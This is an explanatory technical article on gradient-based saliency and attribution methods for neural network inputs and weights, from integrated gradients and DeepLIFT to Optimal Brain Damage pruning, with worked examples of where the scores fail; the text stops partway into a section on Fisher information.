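# Gradient-based saliency and attribution for neural network inputs and weights, and where the scores fail

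## What it means to score importance with a derivative

Gradient-based attribution methods estimate how much each input to a neural network, or each number inside it, matters to the network's output. They use derivatives, which measure how fast the output changes when one quantity changes and the rest stay fixed. Researchers use the resulting scores to find which pixels drove an image classifier's decision, and to choose which parts of a trained network to delete to make it smaller or alter to remove an ability.

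A neural network is a function that takes an input x, such as the brightness values of an image's pixels, and combines it with a long list of learned numbers w, the weights, to compute an output f(x, w), such as a score for the class "rooster". The network consists of layers of simple units. Each unit computes a weighted sum of the values it receives and passes it through a fixed nonlinear function, often the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, written max(0, z), which keeps positive sums and turns negative ones into zero. The result is the unit's activation for that input. During training, an optimiser adjusts the weights to lower the loss, a second function that measures how wrong the outputs are.

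The gradient is the list of derivatives of a single number, such as a class score or a loss, with respect to many inputs, activations or weights. An attribution score is any number meant to measure how much one of those quantities matters. A saliency map is the set of attribution scores for all the inputs of one example, usually drawn as a heat map over the image.

### One backward pass

Networks have too many inputs and weights to work out each derivative separately. Backpropagation computes them all together by applying the chain rule from the output back towards the input.

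A network with one input, two weights and one ReLU computes a = w₁x, h = max(0, a) and y = w₂h. With x = 2, w₁ = 3 and w₂ = 0.5, the forward pass gives a = 6, h = 6 and y = 3. The backward pass starts from y and multiplies the result of each step by the next local derivative. The derivative of y with respect to w₂ is h = 6, and with respect to h it is w₂ = 0.5. The ReLU has slope 1 here because its input is positive, so the derivative with respect to a is also 0.5. The derivative with respect to w₁ is then 0.5 × 2 = 1, and with respect to x it is 0.5 × 3 = 1.5. In a larger network, where one value feeds several later units, the backward pass adds up the derivatives from each route.

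*Automatic Differentiation in Machine Learning* (Baydin, Pearlmutter and colleagues, 2015) describes backpropagation as a case of reverse-mode automatic differentiation, a general technique for differentiating numerical programs. Several groups invented backpropagation independently before it became famous in 1986 as a way to train networks. Training needs only the derivatives with respect to the weights, but the same backward pass can also compute the derivatives with respect to the inputs.

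Another way to score importance is to nudge each quantity a little and rerun the network, but this takes n + 1 runs for n quantities, which is impractical for a network with a billion weights. Backpropagation avoids this growth. Baydin and colleagues report that the whole gradient takes less than six times the computation of evaluating the function once, and typically two to three times. When they timed both approaches on a physics formula with 50 variables, nudging took about 29 times as long as evaluating the formula, while reverse mode, the method backpropagation uses, took about twice as long. The textbook *Mathematical Foundations of Deep Learning* (2026) gives a somewhat higher multiple, often four to five.

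Baur and Strassen proved in 1983 that this multiple is at most five for rational functions. *On the complexity of nonsmooth automatic differentiation* (Bolte, Boustany and colleagues, 2022) extends the principle to functions with kinks, including ReLU networks, again with a bound that does not depend on the number of inputs. Computing the gradient takes extra memory because the backward pass needs values from the forward pass.

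Measuring importance by removal is much slower than computing a gradient. In the classic version, described in *Salience Maps* (Bau, 2024), an experimenter slides a small grey square across an image and records the drop in the class score at each position. One image takes hundreds of runs. *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks* (Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues, 2017) reports that more elaborate removal tests can take hours per image. Speed is the main advantage of gradients over removal tests, which directly measure what many users of the scores want to know.

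### Sensitivity and contribution

A derivative measures sensitivity, which is how much the output would change if an input or weight changed slightly. Researchers often want to know contribution instead, which is how much the output would change if that input or weight were removed. Sensitivity and contribution can rank the same inputs or weights in opposite orders, even in a model simple enough to work out by hand.

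Ancona and colleagues give the example of a person with two investments, whose capital in ten years will be C = 1.05·x₁ + 10·x₂, where x₁ and x₂ are the amounts invested. The derivatives are 1.05 and 10, so an extra dollar would return more in the second investment. But if the person puts $100,000 into the first and $1,000 into the second, the first supplies $105,000 of the final $115,000 and the second only $10,000. Both rankings are correct, but it would be a mistake to use the derivatives, which show where to put the next dollar, to judge where the final capital came from.

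This confusion is easier to fall into with images, because a heat map does not show which question it was made to answer. In *Methods for Interpreting and Understanding Deep Neural Networks*, Montavon, Samek and Müller (2017) distinguish "what makes this image more/less a car?" from "what makes this image a car?" They note that squared derivatives break down the local variation of the output but do not explain its value. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2017) illustrates this with a photograph of a rooster partly hidden behind yellow flowers. A sensitivity map can mark the flowers, even though they are not evidence of a rooster, because changing those pixels in the right way would uncover more of the bird and raise the score.

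*Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization* (2019) argues that one map cannot do both jobs. A map over D inputs holds D numbers, but even a linear model has D + 1 parameters, one slope per input and a constant.

The word "saliency" adds to the confusion because it has been used for both sensitivity and contribution. In work on images, a "saliency map" originally meant the absolute value of the derivative at each pixel, which is a sensitivity. In work on weights, saliency originally meant a contribution. *Optimal Brain Damage* (Le Cun, Denker and Solla, 1989), an early paper on pruning (removing weights to make a network smaller), defined a weight's saliency as the change in the training objective when that weight is deleted. Measuring this change for every weight was far too laborious, so the researchers estimated it with derivatives.

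Contribution is also ambiguous, because an input can be removed in several ways. A pixel can be set to black, covered in grey or blurred, and each choice may give a different number. Ablation means setting a weight, unit or feature to zero or to some reference value and measuring what changes, which is an intervention on the network's computation. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, warn against reading an input's attribution score as a causal effect in the world, which would need further assumptions about how the data arose. A medical model's output may fall when the value for some symptom is set to zero, but a doctor can't infer from this what treating the symptom would do.

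### The first-order estimate

The link between the two questions is the first-order Taylor expansion, which treats the function as a straight line (or, with many inputs, a flat plane) through the current point:

f(x + δ) ≈ f(x) + Σᵢ δᵢ · ∂f/∂xᵢ

Removing input i by setting it to zero means choosing δᵢ = −xᵢ and leaving the other inputs alone. The expansion then gives

f(x) − f(x with xᵢ = 0) ≈ xᵢ · ∂f/∂xᵢ

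The right-hand side is gradient times input, and *Not Just a Black Box* (2016) describes it in these terms, as a first-order approximation to the effect of zeroing the input. The same step for a weight wⱼ and a loss L gives

L(w with wⱼ = 0) − L(w) ≈ −wⱼ · ∂L/∂wⱼ

which is weight times gradient with the sign flipped. So multiplying by the value is more than a cosmetic step that sharpens the picture. It turns a sensitivity into an estimate of a contribution.

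Ancona and colleagues write the exact effect of zeroing xᵢ as xᵢ times the average of the derivative as that input moves from zero to its present value. Gradient times input estimates this effect by using the derivative at the present value instead of the average. The two agree exactly when the function is linear between zero and xᵢ, and closely when xᵢ is small or the derivative hardly varies over that range. For a smooth function, the leading error is ½·xᵢ² times the second derivative, so it grows with the square of the input's distance from zero.

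ReLU networks are piecewise linear, so the estimate is exact as long as no unit switches on or off while the input moves to zero. If one does, the estimate can be much too high or much too low. *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences* (Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje, 2017) gives the example of a unit that computes max(0, x − 10). At x = 11 the output and the derivative are both 1, so gradient times input is 11, but setting x to zero lowers the output by only 1.

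Montavon and colleagues show that in a ReLU network without bias terms, the gradient-times-input scores add up exactly to the output, as in the small network above, where 2 × 1.5 = 3. The individual scores can still be wrong. For f = max(0, x₁ − x₂) at x₁ = 3 and x₂ = 1, the scores are 3 and −1, which add up to the output of 2, but zeroing x₁ lowers the output by 2, not 3.

The estimate also ignores interactions. Its prediction for removing several inputs or weights together is the sum of its predictions for removing each one alone, which matters when pruning thousands of weights at once. For f = x₁x₂ at (1, 1), it correctly predicts a drop of 1 for removing either input alone, but it predicts a drop of 2 for removing both, when the actual drop is 1.

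### Saturation

The failure that comes up most often is saturation, where the output barely responds to small changes in an input or weight even though removing it would change the output noticeably. *Investigating Saturation Effects in Integrated Gradients* (2020) describes saturation as a flattening of the model's output around the input.

Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, use the one-ReLU function f(x) = 1 − max(0, 1 − x). It rises in a straight line from 0 at x = 0 to 1 at x = 1 and stays at 1 from there on. At x = 2 the gradient is 0, and gradient times input is therefore 0 too. Yet moving x to 0 lowers the output from 1 to 0, so the input accounts for all of it. The exact formula gets this right: the derivative is 1 for half the journey and 0 for the other half, the average is ½, and 2 × ½ = 1. (Integrated gradients, a widely used method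 for inputs, apply this kind of averaging to all inputs at once.)

Suppose the loss for a single weight w is L(w) = ½·4·(w − 0.5)², which is lowest at w = 0.5. The gradient there is 0, but setting w to 0 raises the loss by 0.5. A few other starting points show where the estimate works and where it fails.

| Function and starting value | Gradient | Predicted change on setting to zero | Actual change |
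|---|---|---|---|
| f at x = 0.5 | 1 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| f at x = 2 | 0 | 0 | −1 |
| L at w = 0.05 | −1.8 | +0.09 | +0.095 |
| L at w = 0.5 | 0 | 0 | +0.5 |
| L at w = 0.6 | 0.4 | −0.24 | +0.48 |

The last row is arguably the worst. The weight is slightly past its best value, so a small decrease would lower the loss. The straight line extends that improvement to a weight of zero and so predicts that deletion will lower the loss, when deletion raises it.

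This is no rare accident for weights. Training pushes the gradient of the loss towards zero, so a well-trained network tends to sit near the bottom of the bowl, where the first-order estimate carries the least information about deletion. (Second-order weight scores add the curvature, which in this example recovers the missing 0.5 exactly.)

Classifiers can also saturate at the output. If a probability p is the standard logistic function of a score, its derivative with respect to that score is p(1 − p), which is 0.25 at p = 0.5 and about 0.01 at p = 0.99. This shrinks the gradients of all the pixels by the same factor, so their ranking does not change. Saturation inside the network is a bigger problem because it can reduce the gradients of some inputs to near zero without affecting others.

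Removal tests can have the same problem. Shrikumar and colleagues describe a small network in which two inputs both equal 1 and either one is enough to bring the output to its maximum. The gradient is zero for both. Setting only one input to 0 doesn't change the output, so ablating one input at a time also scores both as irrelevant. The output falls only when both are removed together. Ablation measures the exact effect of a particular removal, but when inputs are redundant, that effect can be a poor guide to what the network relies on.

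### Inputs, activations and weights

These scores can be computed for inputs, activations and weights, using the same arithmetic for each. In the small network above, value times derivative is 3 for the input, for the activation h and for each of the two weights, and setting any one of them to zero does lower the output by 3. Scores for inputs and activations concern one example at a time, but a weight is used on every example, so its score usually comes from a loss averaged over many examples. *Towards Unified Attribution in Explainable AI, Data-Centric AI, and Mechanistic Interpretability* (Zhang, Han and colleagues, 2025) treats tracing an output back to the training examples that shaped it as a separate attribution problem.

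Weight scores are also used in diffusion models, the networks behind many image generators. In training, a program adds a known amount of random noise to a picture, and the network learns to predict that noise from the noisy picture and the timestep, a number that gives the noise level. To make a new image, the program starts from pure noise and removes a little of the predicted noise at each timestep until a picture remains. The network uses the same weights at every timestep, but the derivative of the loss with respect to one weight may be large at one noise level and close to zero at another.

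## How gradients are used to score inputs

Researchers developed most input-scoring methods for image classifiers between 2013 and 2017, usually to fix a flaw in an earlier method. All of them use the backward pass, but they differ in where they evaluate the derivatives and how they then use them.

### The plain gradient

Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, started from a linear classifier, where the size of each pixel's coefficient shows how strongly that pixel affects the class score S. For a deep network they used the derivatives in place of the coefficients, so each pixel's score is the size of its derivative:

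sᵢ = |∂S/∂xᵢ|

Computing a gradient saliency map takes one forward pass, one backward pass from the chosen class score, and an absolute value. For colour images, "Deep Inside Convolutional Networks" keeps the largest value across each pixel's three channels. It uses the raw class score instead of the probability because the probability can also rise when the scores of other classes fall.

The maps were good enough to help find objects. Simonyan and colleagues treated the top 5% of pixels as object and the lowest 30% as background, then used colour-based segmentation to label the rest, because a map may highlight only the part of an object most useful for classifying it. This gave an error of 46.4% in the 2013 ImageNet localisation contest. The winning entry had an error of 29.9%, but it was trained on object positions, while their network was trained only on image labels.

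The absolute value hides whether brightening a pixel would raise or lower the score. The map also takes no account of how bright the pixel is.

### Gradient times input

Multiplying by the input restores both:

sᵢ = xᵢ · ∂S/∂xᵢ

Gupta and Arora (2019), in *A Simple Saliency Method That Passes the Sanity Checks*, give a short proof that the scores xᵢ · ∂f/∂xᵢ add up to the output in a ReLU network without biases (constants added inside the units). Scaling the input of such a network by a positive number λ scales the output by the same number, so f(λx) = λf(x). Differentiating both sides with respect to λ and setting λ = 1 gives Σᵢ xᵢ · ∂f/∂xᵢ = f(x). The scaling property fails in networks with biases, but in VGG-19, an image classifier that has them, Gupta and Arora found that the sum of the scores still rose roughly in line with the class score. They had no theory to explain this.

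Multiplying the gradient by the image also makes the image itself visible in the map. In maps for a handwritten 3, the 3 was clearly visible even for the labels "5" and "7". A pixel with the value zero always scores zero, regardless of how the network uses it.

### Guided backpropagation

Gradient maps tend to look speckled. *Striving for Simplicity* (2014) introduced guided backpropagation, which changes the backward pass at each ReLU to give cleaner pictures of what activates a unit deep inside a network. Ordinary backpropagation lets a signal through if the ReLU's input was positive on the forward pass. An earlier technique, the deconvolutional network or "deconvnet", lets it through if the signal itself is positive. Guided backpropagation lets it through only if both are positive.

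| ReLU's forward input | Signal arriving from above | Backpropagation | Deconvnet | Guided backpropagation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| 2 | −3 | −3 | 0 | 0 |
| −1 | 3 | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| −1 | −3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Guided backpropagation differs from the gradient in the second row, where it discards signals from units that count against the output. *White Box Methods for Explanations of Convolutional Neural Networks in Image Classification* (2021) found that this gives fewer pixels a high score and makes the picture look slightly sharper. But the result is no longer a true derivative, as *Striving for Simplicity* acknowledges. Shrikumar and colleagues point out that the method can miss inputs that lower the output and does not address saturation. Later proofs and randomisation tests also gave reason to doubt how much these sharp maps depend on what the network has learned.

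### Layer-wise relevance propagation and DeepLIFT

Layer-wise relevance propagation, or LRP, which Bach and colleagues introduced in 2015, passes back shares of the output instead of derivatives. In its basic rule, a unit j with relevance Rⱼ divides it among its inputs in proportion to what each one supplied:

Rᵢ = Σⱼ (aᵢwᵢⱼ / Σₖ aₖwₖⱼ) · Rⱼ

Here aᵢ is the activation of input i and wᵢⱼ is the weight that connects it to unit j. If a unit has relevance 10 and its two inputs contributed 4 and 1, they receive 8 and 2. *Not Just a Black Box* shows that in a ReLU network the basic rule reduces to gradient times input, provided the denominators include the biases. Each denominator is then the unit's own activation, which cancels against the same activation in the numerator one layer up. This leaves the input multiplied by a product of weights, which is the derivative. Basic LRP therefore has the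 same faults as gradient times input.

DeepLIFT, the method of Shrikumar and colleagues, replaces the slope at a point with the slope between two points. It runs the network on the input and on a baseline, a reference input such as a black image, and records how much every unit changes. At a ReLU, the backward pass then multiplies by

m = (change in output) / (change in input)

instead of by 0 or 1. For max(0, x − 10) at x = 11 with a baseline of 0, the output has changed by 1 and the input by 11. The multiplier is 1/11 and the score is 1, the true effect of removal, where gradient times input gives 11. In the network with two redundant inputs, for which the gradient and one-at-a-time ablation both give zero, DeepLIFT gives each input ½. It still needs only one backward pass.

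Sundararajan and colleagues object that the chain rule doesn't hold for these finite slopes, so the scores can depend on how a network happens to compute a function. A simplified version of their example uses two networks:

A = max(0, x₁ − 1 − x₂)
B = max(0, max(0, x₁ − 1) − x₂)

A and B have the same output for all inputs of zero or more. At (3, 1), both output 1, but with a baseline of (0, 0), DeepLIFT scores the inputs 1.5 and −0.5 for A and 2 and −1 for B. True derivatives don't differ in this way, because they depend only on the function.

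### Grad-CAM

*Grad-CAM* (2016) gives up on scoring single pixels. It works on convolutional networks, whose layers slide small filters across the image and produce a grid of activations, or feature map, for each filter. In the last such layer a position stands for a whole region of the image. Bau sets out the computation. First average the derivatives of the class score y over all N positions of feature map k:

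αₖ = (1/N) · Σᵢⱼ ∂y/∂hᵏᵢⱼ

Then add up the feature maps at each position, weighted by these averages:

map at (i, j) = Σₖ αₖ · hᵏᵢⱼ

If two feature maps have average gradients of 0.5 and −0.2 and activations of 4 and 5 at some position, that position scores 0.5 × 4 − 0.2 × 5 = 1. The original method then sets negative scores to zero and enlarges the grid of scores to the size of the image.

The Grad-CAM map is blurry, but often clear enough to show which region mattered. Bau notes that the averaging step works well in practice but has no simple theoretical justification. The Grad-CAM paper also multiplies the map by guided backpropagation to recover fine detail, but Shrikumar and colleagues note that this brings back the problem of discarded negative signals.

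### SmoothGrad

In a ReLU network the gradient can jump when a tiny change in the input switches a unit on or off. *SmoothGrad* (2017) deals with this by adding random noise to the image n times, computing a map M for each noisy copy and averaging them:

SmoothGrad(x) = (1/n) · Σₖ M(x + εₖ)

Each εₖ is a fresh sample of noise. Any gradient-based map can serve as M, and the researchers found that averaging also made integrated gradients and guided backpropagation look more coherent. Training the network on noisy images also made the maps less noisy, and combining it with averaging worked best.

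Averaging gradients over a neighbourhood helps with saturation only when the edge of the flat region is nearby. The function 1 − max(0, 1 − x) is flat from x = 1 onwards. With Gaussian noise of standard deviation 0.5, SmoothGrad's expected score is 0.49 at x = 1.01 but only 0.02 at x = 2, even though setting the input to 0 would lower the output by 1 in both cases.

### Integrated gradients

Integrated gradients avoid this by averaging the gradient all the way from a baseline x′ to the input x. Sundararajan and colleagues define the score of input i as

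IGᵢ(x) = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) · ∫₀¹ ∂f(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

As α goes from 0 to 1, the point x′ + α(x − x′) moves in a straight line from the baseline to the input. With a black baseline, this amounts to slowly turning up the brightness of the image. In practice a program replaces the integral with a sum over m evenly spaced points:

IGᵢ(x) ≈ (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) · (1/m) · Σₖ₌₁ᵐ ∂f(x′ + (k/m)(x − x′))/∂xᵢ

Integrated gradients builds m images that blend the baseline with the input, computes a gradient for each, averages the gradients, and multiplies the average by the difference between the input and the baseline. With a baseline of zero and m = 1, this is gradient times input. Sundararajan and colleagues found that an m of 20 to 300 usually brings the result within 5% of the integral.

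The scores satisfy completeness, which means that they add up to f(x) − f(x′). To prove it, let g(α) = f(x′ + α(x − x′)) be the output along the path. By the chain rule,

g′(α) = Σᵢ (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) · ∂f(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ

Integrating the right-hand side from 0 to 1 gives the sum of the IGᵢ, and integrating the left-hand side gives g(1) − g(0) = f(x) − f(x′) by the fundamental theorem of calculus. This still holds for ReLU networks as long as the path crosses the kinks only at isolated points, because those points add nothing to the integral.

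Programmers can use completeness to check whether the sum has enough steps. If the scores don't add up to the difference in output, it needs more. The check doesn't show whether the total is divided correctly among the inputs.

### Three methods on one function

The function

f(x₁, x₂) = x₁ + 6x₂ − 4·max(0, x₂ − 1)

has two inputs and one ReLU. The slope in x₁ is always 1. The slope in x₂ is 6 until x₂ reaches 1, and 2 after that. At x₁ = 6 and x₂ = 2 the output is 14, and at the baseline (0, 0) it is 0.

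| Method | Score of x₁ | Score of x₂ | Higher score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 1 | 2 | x₂ |
| Gradient times input | 6 | 4 | x₁ |
| Integrated gradients | 6 | 8 | x₂ |

Gradient times input uses a slope of 2 for x₂ all the way from zero, so it misses the steep part, and its scores add up to only 10. Integrated gradients average the slopes 6 and 2 to get 4, which gives x₂ a score of 4 × 2 = 8. Here, integrated gradients and the plain gradient both rank x₂ first, but only by coincidence. If x₁ is 10 instead of 6, the plain gradient still ranks x₂ first, while integrated gradients rank x₁ first, by 10 to 8.

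Setting x₁ to zero lowers the output by 6, and setting x₂ to zero lowers it by 8. Integrated gradients match these ablation results exactly because the two inputs don't interact, which is rarely true of pixels. With only m = 5 steps, the score of x₂ is 7.2 instead of 8, and the completeness check reveals the error because the scores sum to 13.2 instead of 14.

Attribution methods disagree similarly on real models. Krishna and colleagues, cited by Sarpong and Commey, compared six methods on four tasks and found that the median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5.

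### Choosing the baseline

Because of the factor (xᵢ − x′ᵢ), an input equal to its baseline always scores zero. With a black baseline, every black pixel scores zero, even if the network relies on those pixels to detect a black object.

Suppose f(x₁, x₂) = max(0, x₂ − x₁) detects a dark pixel next to a bright one, and the image has x₁ = 0 (black) and x₂ = 1 (white). The output is 1. Integrated gradients then give:

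| Baseline | Output at baseline | Score of black pixel | Score of white pixel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Grey (0.5, 0.5) | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| White (1, 1) | 0 | 1 | 0 |

Every row uses the same function and image and satisfies completeness, but the credit moves entirely from one pixel to the other. Each row correctly describes a different comparison. In practice, people go wrong by reading a heat map without knowing what the comparison was.

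Sundararajan and colleagues recommend a baseline that contains no signal and gives an output close to zero, but all three baselines in the table meet the second condition. The first condition excludes inputs such as a picture of a microscope altered imperceptibly until its score for "elephant" is zero. If that picture were the baseline for an elephant, traces of the microscope might show up in the map. Shrikumar and colleagues suggest asking what to measure differences against. For DNA sequences they used either the typical frequency of each letter or an average over many shuffled copies of the sequence.

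Expected gradients take the averaging further. *Improving performance of deep learning models with axiomatic attribution priors* (2019) introduced the method to avoid having to pick a single baseline. It draws baselines from a set of data D, usually the training examples:

EGᵢ(x) = E[(xᵢ − x′ᵢ) · ∂f(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ]

E averages over random baselines x′ from D and random values of α between 0 and 1. A program can estimate this average by repeatedly drawing a baseline and an α and computing one gradient. This takes little enough computation to do during training, and the researchers used it to train networks whose scores had properties they wanted, such as being concentrated on few inputs. The scores add up to f(x) minus the average output over the baselines. In the two-pixel example, with black and white baselines equally likely, each pixel gets ½. The user still has to choose D, and if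 D is mostly dark pictures, dark pixels will again get little credit.

*Path-Sampled Integrated Gradients* (2026) instead averages over baselines that lie on the line between the original baseline and the input. This gives more influence to gradients near the input, but the scores lose completeness. Their sum falls short by the average output at the sampled baselines minus the output at the original one. For the function in the previous section at (6, 2), with baselines spread evenly along the line, both inputs now score 3, for a total of 6 instead of 14.

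### Choosing the path

The straight line is also a choice. Any smooth path γ(t) from the baseline to the input gives a set of scores

Aᵢ = ∫₀¹ ∂f(γ(t))/∂γᵢ · γᵢ′(t) dt

and the proof of completeness works for all of them. Take f = min(x₁, x₂), with a baseline of (0, 0) and an input of (1, 3), where the output is 1. On the straight line x₁ is always the smaller, so it gets all the credit. A path that raises x₁ first and x₂ afterwards gives all the credit to x₂, because the minimum stays at 0 until x₂ moves. Averaging over both orders gives each input ½, which is the answer from Shapley values, a rule for dividing credit that comes from game theory. Sundararajan and colleagues accept that preferring one of these answers is "somewhat subjective".

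For images, researchers mainly object that the straight line passes through pictures unlike anything in the training data. The network's gradients can be erratic there, and the integral adds them into the score. *FRInGe* (2026) reviews previously proposed alternatives. Blur Integrated Gradients starts from a blurred image and sharpens it. Guided Integrated Gradients moves the pixels with the smallest derivatives first to avoid steep and noisy regions. *Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution* (Kim and Lee, 2026) uses singular value decomposition to split the difference between image and baseline into components, then adds the largest first so that broad structure appears before detail.

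A generative model, which has learned what realistic images look like, can help to keep the path close to them. *Denoising Diffusion Path* did this with a diffusion model in 2024. Kim, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *Manifold-Aligned Guided Integrated Gradients for Reliable Feature Attribution*, use a variational autoencoder, a pair of networks in which an encoder compresses an image into a short code and a decoder turns the code back into an image. Their method encodes the baseline and the input, then moves from one code to the other in steps. At each step it:

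1. decodes the current code into an image;
2. computes the derivative of the classifier's output with respect to each number in the code;
3. moves only the numbers with the smallest derivatives towards their target values.

The pixel scores come from the decoded images x⁽ᵏ⁾ along the way:

Aᵢ = Σₖ ∂f(x⁽ᵏ⁾)/∂xᵢ · (xᵢ⁽ᵏ⁺¹⁾ − xᵢ⁽ᵏ⁾)

Changing one number in the autoencoder's code changes many pixels together, much as pixels vary together in real photographs, whereas Guided Integrated Gradients changes pixels separately. Kim and colleagues prove that the path stays among realistic images if the autoencoder is perfect, but real autoencoders are not. The last step also jumps from a decoded image to the actual photograph, so it includes whatever the autoencoder failed to reproduce. Kim and colleagues report better results than earlier path methods on three image datasets. However, the scores depend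 on the autoencoder as well as the classifier, so a different autoencoder could give a different map.

*Beyond Single Path Integrated Gradients for Reliable Input Attribution* (2023) combines scores from many random paths and finds that this reduces noise. It generates the paths with a stick-breaking process, which splits a whole into random pieces.

*Attribution via Distributional Paths for Information Revelation* (2026) uses a path of probability distributions instead of images. Each point on the path is a distribution over possible values of each input, and the method integrates the gradient of the expected output as the distributions change. An intermediate point can then represent uncertainty about a pixel's value instead of a pixel that is half as bright. The scores still satisfy completeness.

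This work has made paths more realistic, but it hasn't identified one path as the correct one. In the min(x₁, x₂) example, the credit would depend on the order in which the inputs moved even if every point on every path were realistic.

### What changes with language models

A language model takes in text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. A token can't be varied gradually the way a pixel's brightness can, but the model converts each token into an embedding, a list of perhaps thousands of numbers that can be. Integrated gradients scores each of these numbers separately, and the user has to combine the scores into one per token. Adding them up preserves completeness, but adding up their absolute values does not.

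The usual baseline is an embedding of all zeros. No token has this embedding, but Sundararajan and colleagues found that it works well, and suggested that training tends to give unimportant words small embeddings. They used this baseline on a small model that predicts what type of answer a question needs. The scores highlighted sensible cues, such as "how many" for a number, but also showed that the model treated the name "charles" as a sign of a yes/no question. As with a fading photograph, the path from zero to a real embedding passes through unrealistic inputs, since almost no point on it matches any text.

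The user must also choose which output to explain. A classifier has one score for each class, but a language model's reply has many tokens, each with its own probability. For a translation system, Sundararajan and colleagues scored the input separately for each output token and found, for example, that German "und" depended mostly on English "and". *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) computes one set of prompt scores for a whole chunk of output. It also scores concepts the model represents internally, which may mean more to a reader than single tokens.

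Whether to explain each output token separately or the reply as a whole largely determines how much computation is needed. The translation system was so nonlinear that it needed 100 to 1,000 steps per path. At 100 steps, explaining each token of a 500-token reply separately takes 50,000 forward and backward passes. Explaining the sum of all 500 log-probabilities takes only 100, because the gradient of a sum is the sum of the gradients. But a prompt word that made one part of the reply more likely and another part less likely can score close to zero in that sum.

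## How gradients are used to score weights

Researchers first used derivatives to score weights in the late 1980s, for pruning, before the image methods of 2013 to 2017. A pruning score should predict how much deleting a weight or unit will raise the loss. Later researchers also used scores to choose which weights to change or leave alone, which calls for a different formula.

### A switch on each unit

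In 1989, Mozer and Smolensky, in *Skeletonization*, looked for units that a network could do without. They defined a unit's relevance as the error without the unit minus the error with it. To avoid measuring this separately for every unit, they imagined a switch αᵢ that multiplies unit i's activation oᵢ before it reaches the next layer. At αᵢ = 1 the network is unchanged, and at αᵢ = 0 the unit is gone. They estimated the relevance from the derivative at αᵢ = 1:

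relevance of i ≈ −∂E/∂αᵢ = −oᵢ · ∂E/∂oᵢ

The second form, which follows from the chain rule, is the usual first-order estimate applied to an activation.

Saturation affected this estimate from the start. The derivative of a squared error is proportional to the remaining error, so it approaches zero for every unit as the outputs approach their targets. Mozer and Smolensky therefore trained with the squared error but scored units with the absolute error, whose slope doesn't shrink. In one test, one hidden unit handled a rule that covered 15 of 16 inputs, and another handled the exception. Their relevances were 1.49 and 0.17 with the absolute error. With the squared error they were 0.029 and 0.033, which put the units in the wrong order because the network learned the exception last and most of the remaining error came from it.

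They also showed that large weights can belong to unimportant inputs. In a task where one of four inputs was enough to find the answer, training gave the inputs weights of 3.15, 1.23, 0.83 and −0.01, roughly in line with each input's correlation with the answer. The estimated relevance was 0.46 for the first input and within 0.03 of zero for the rest. The measured effect of removing the first input was 5.36, so the estimate was much too small, but it was still highest for the right input.

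In a harder test, the network had to classify toy trains from seven features, although a suitable pair of features was enough. Mozer and Smolensky repeatedly deleted the least relevant input and retrained the network. They ended with a sufficient pair in all 100 runs, while random deletion would be expected to do so in 9.5% of runs. At the end of the paper, they remarked that each connection could have its own switch.

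### The curvature of the loss

Le Cun and colleagues scored individual weights with second derivatives. If each weight wᵢ changes by δᵢ, the loss changes by approximately

Σᵢ gᵢδᵢ + ½ Σᵢ hᵢᵢδᵢ² + ½ Σᵢ≠ⱼ hᵢⱼδᵢδⱼ

where gᵢ is the first derivative and hᵢⱼ is the second derivative with respect to weights i and j. Optimal Brain Damage drops the first sum because a fully trained network is at a minimum, where the gradient is zero. It drops the last sum by assuming that the effects of separate deletions add up, and it ignores higher-order terms by assuming that the loss is nearly quadratic. Deleting a weight means δᵢ = −wᵢ, which leaves

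saliency of i = ½ · hᵢᵢ · wᵢ²

A weight of 0.1 with curvature 100 scores 0.5, while a weight of 1 with curvature 0.2 scores 0.1, so pruning by size would wrongly delete the first weight.

The Hessian matrix, which contains all the second derivatives, had about 6.5 million entries for a network with 2,600 weights. Optimal Brain Damage uses only the diagonal entries hᵢᵢ. It computes them with a backward pass that is much like backpropagation and takes about as much computation as the gradient. The user trains the network, deletes some low-scoring weights and trains again.

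Le Cun and colleagues tested the method on a network that read handwritten digits. Deleting weights by score raised the loss much less than deleting them by size. The sum of the scores predicted the rise in loss well for about the first 800 deletions (roughly 30% of the weights). After that the actual loss rose above the prediction, partly because interactions between deleted weights mattered more and partly because the loss isn't quadratic over the distance from a large weight to zero. With retraining, performance stayed almost the same until they had deleted about 60% of the weights.

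Hassibi and Stork, in *Second order derivatives for network pruning*, found strong interactions between weights in every problem they examined. Their method, Optimal Brain Surgeon, uses the whole Hessian H and lets the other weights adjust to the deletion. It finds the change δ that sets weight q to zero with the smallest rise in the quadratic estimate of the loss. The solution is

saliency of q = w_q² / (2 · [H⁻¹]_qq)

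δ = −(w_q / [H⁻¹]_qq) · (column q of H⁻¹)

where H⁻¹ is the inverse of the Hessian. Suppose a network has three weights, 1, 1.5 and 1, with curvatures 4, 4 and 2, and the mixed derivative between the first two is 3. Optimal Brain Damage scores them 2, 4.5 and 1 and deletes the third. Optimal Brain Surgeon deletes the first, because if the second weight rises from 1.5 to 2.25 to compensate, the loss goes up by only 0.875.

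In a nine-weight network for the exclusive-or problem (output 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1), Hassibi and Stork found that both pruning the smallest weights and Optimal Brain Damage could delete a weight the network needed, and retraining could not repair the damage. Optimal Brain Surgeon deleted the correct weight for every starting point they tried. On three benchmark problems, it matched the accuracy of networks with 58, 39 and 39 weights while using 14, 15 and 4 weights, respectively.

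Hassibi and Stork could compute H⁻¹ in one pass through the training examples, but the matrix grows with the square of the number of weights. For a billion weights it would have 10¹⁸ entries, so using curvature on a large network requires an approximation that takes less memory and computation.

### Fisher information

One such approximation comes from the way Hassibi and Stork computed H. In a network that fits its data well, the Hessian of a squared error is close to an average of products of first derivatives of the outputs. They noted that a loss based on probabilities leads to a similar matrix, the Fisher information. Its diagonal has one number per weight:

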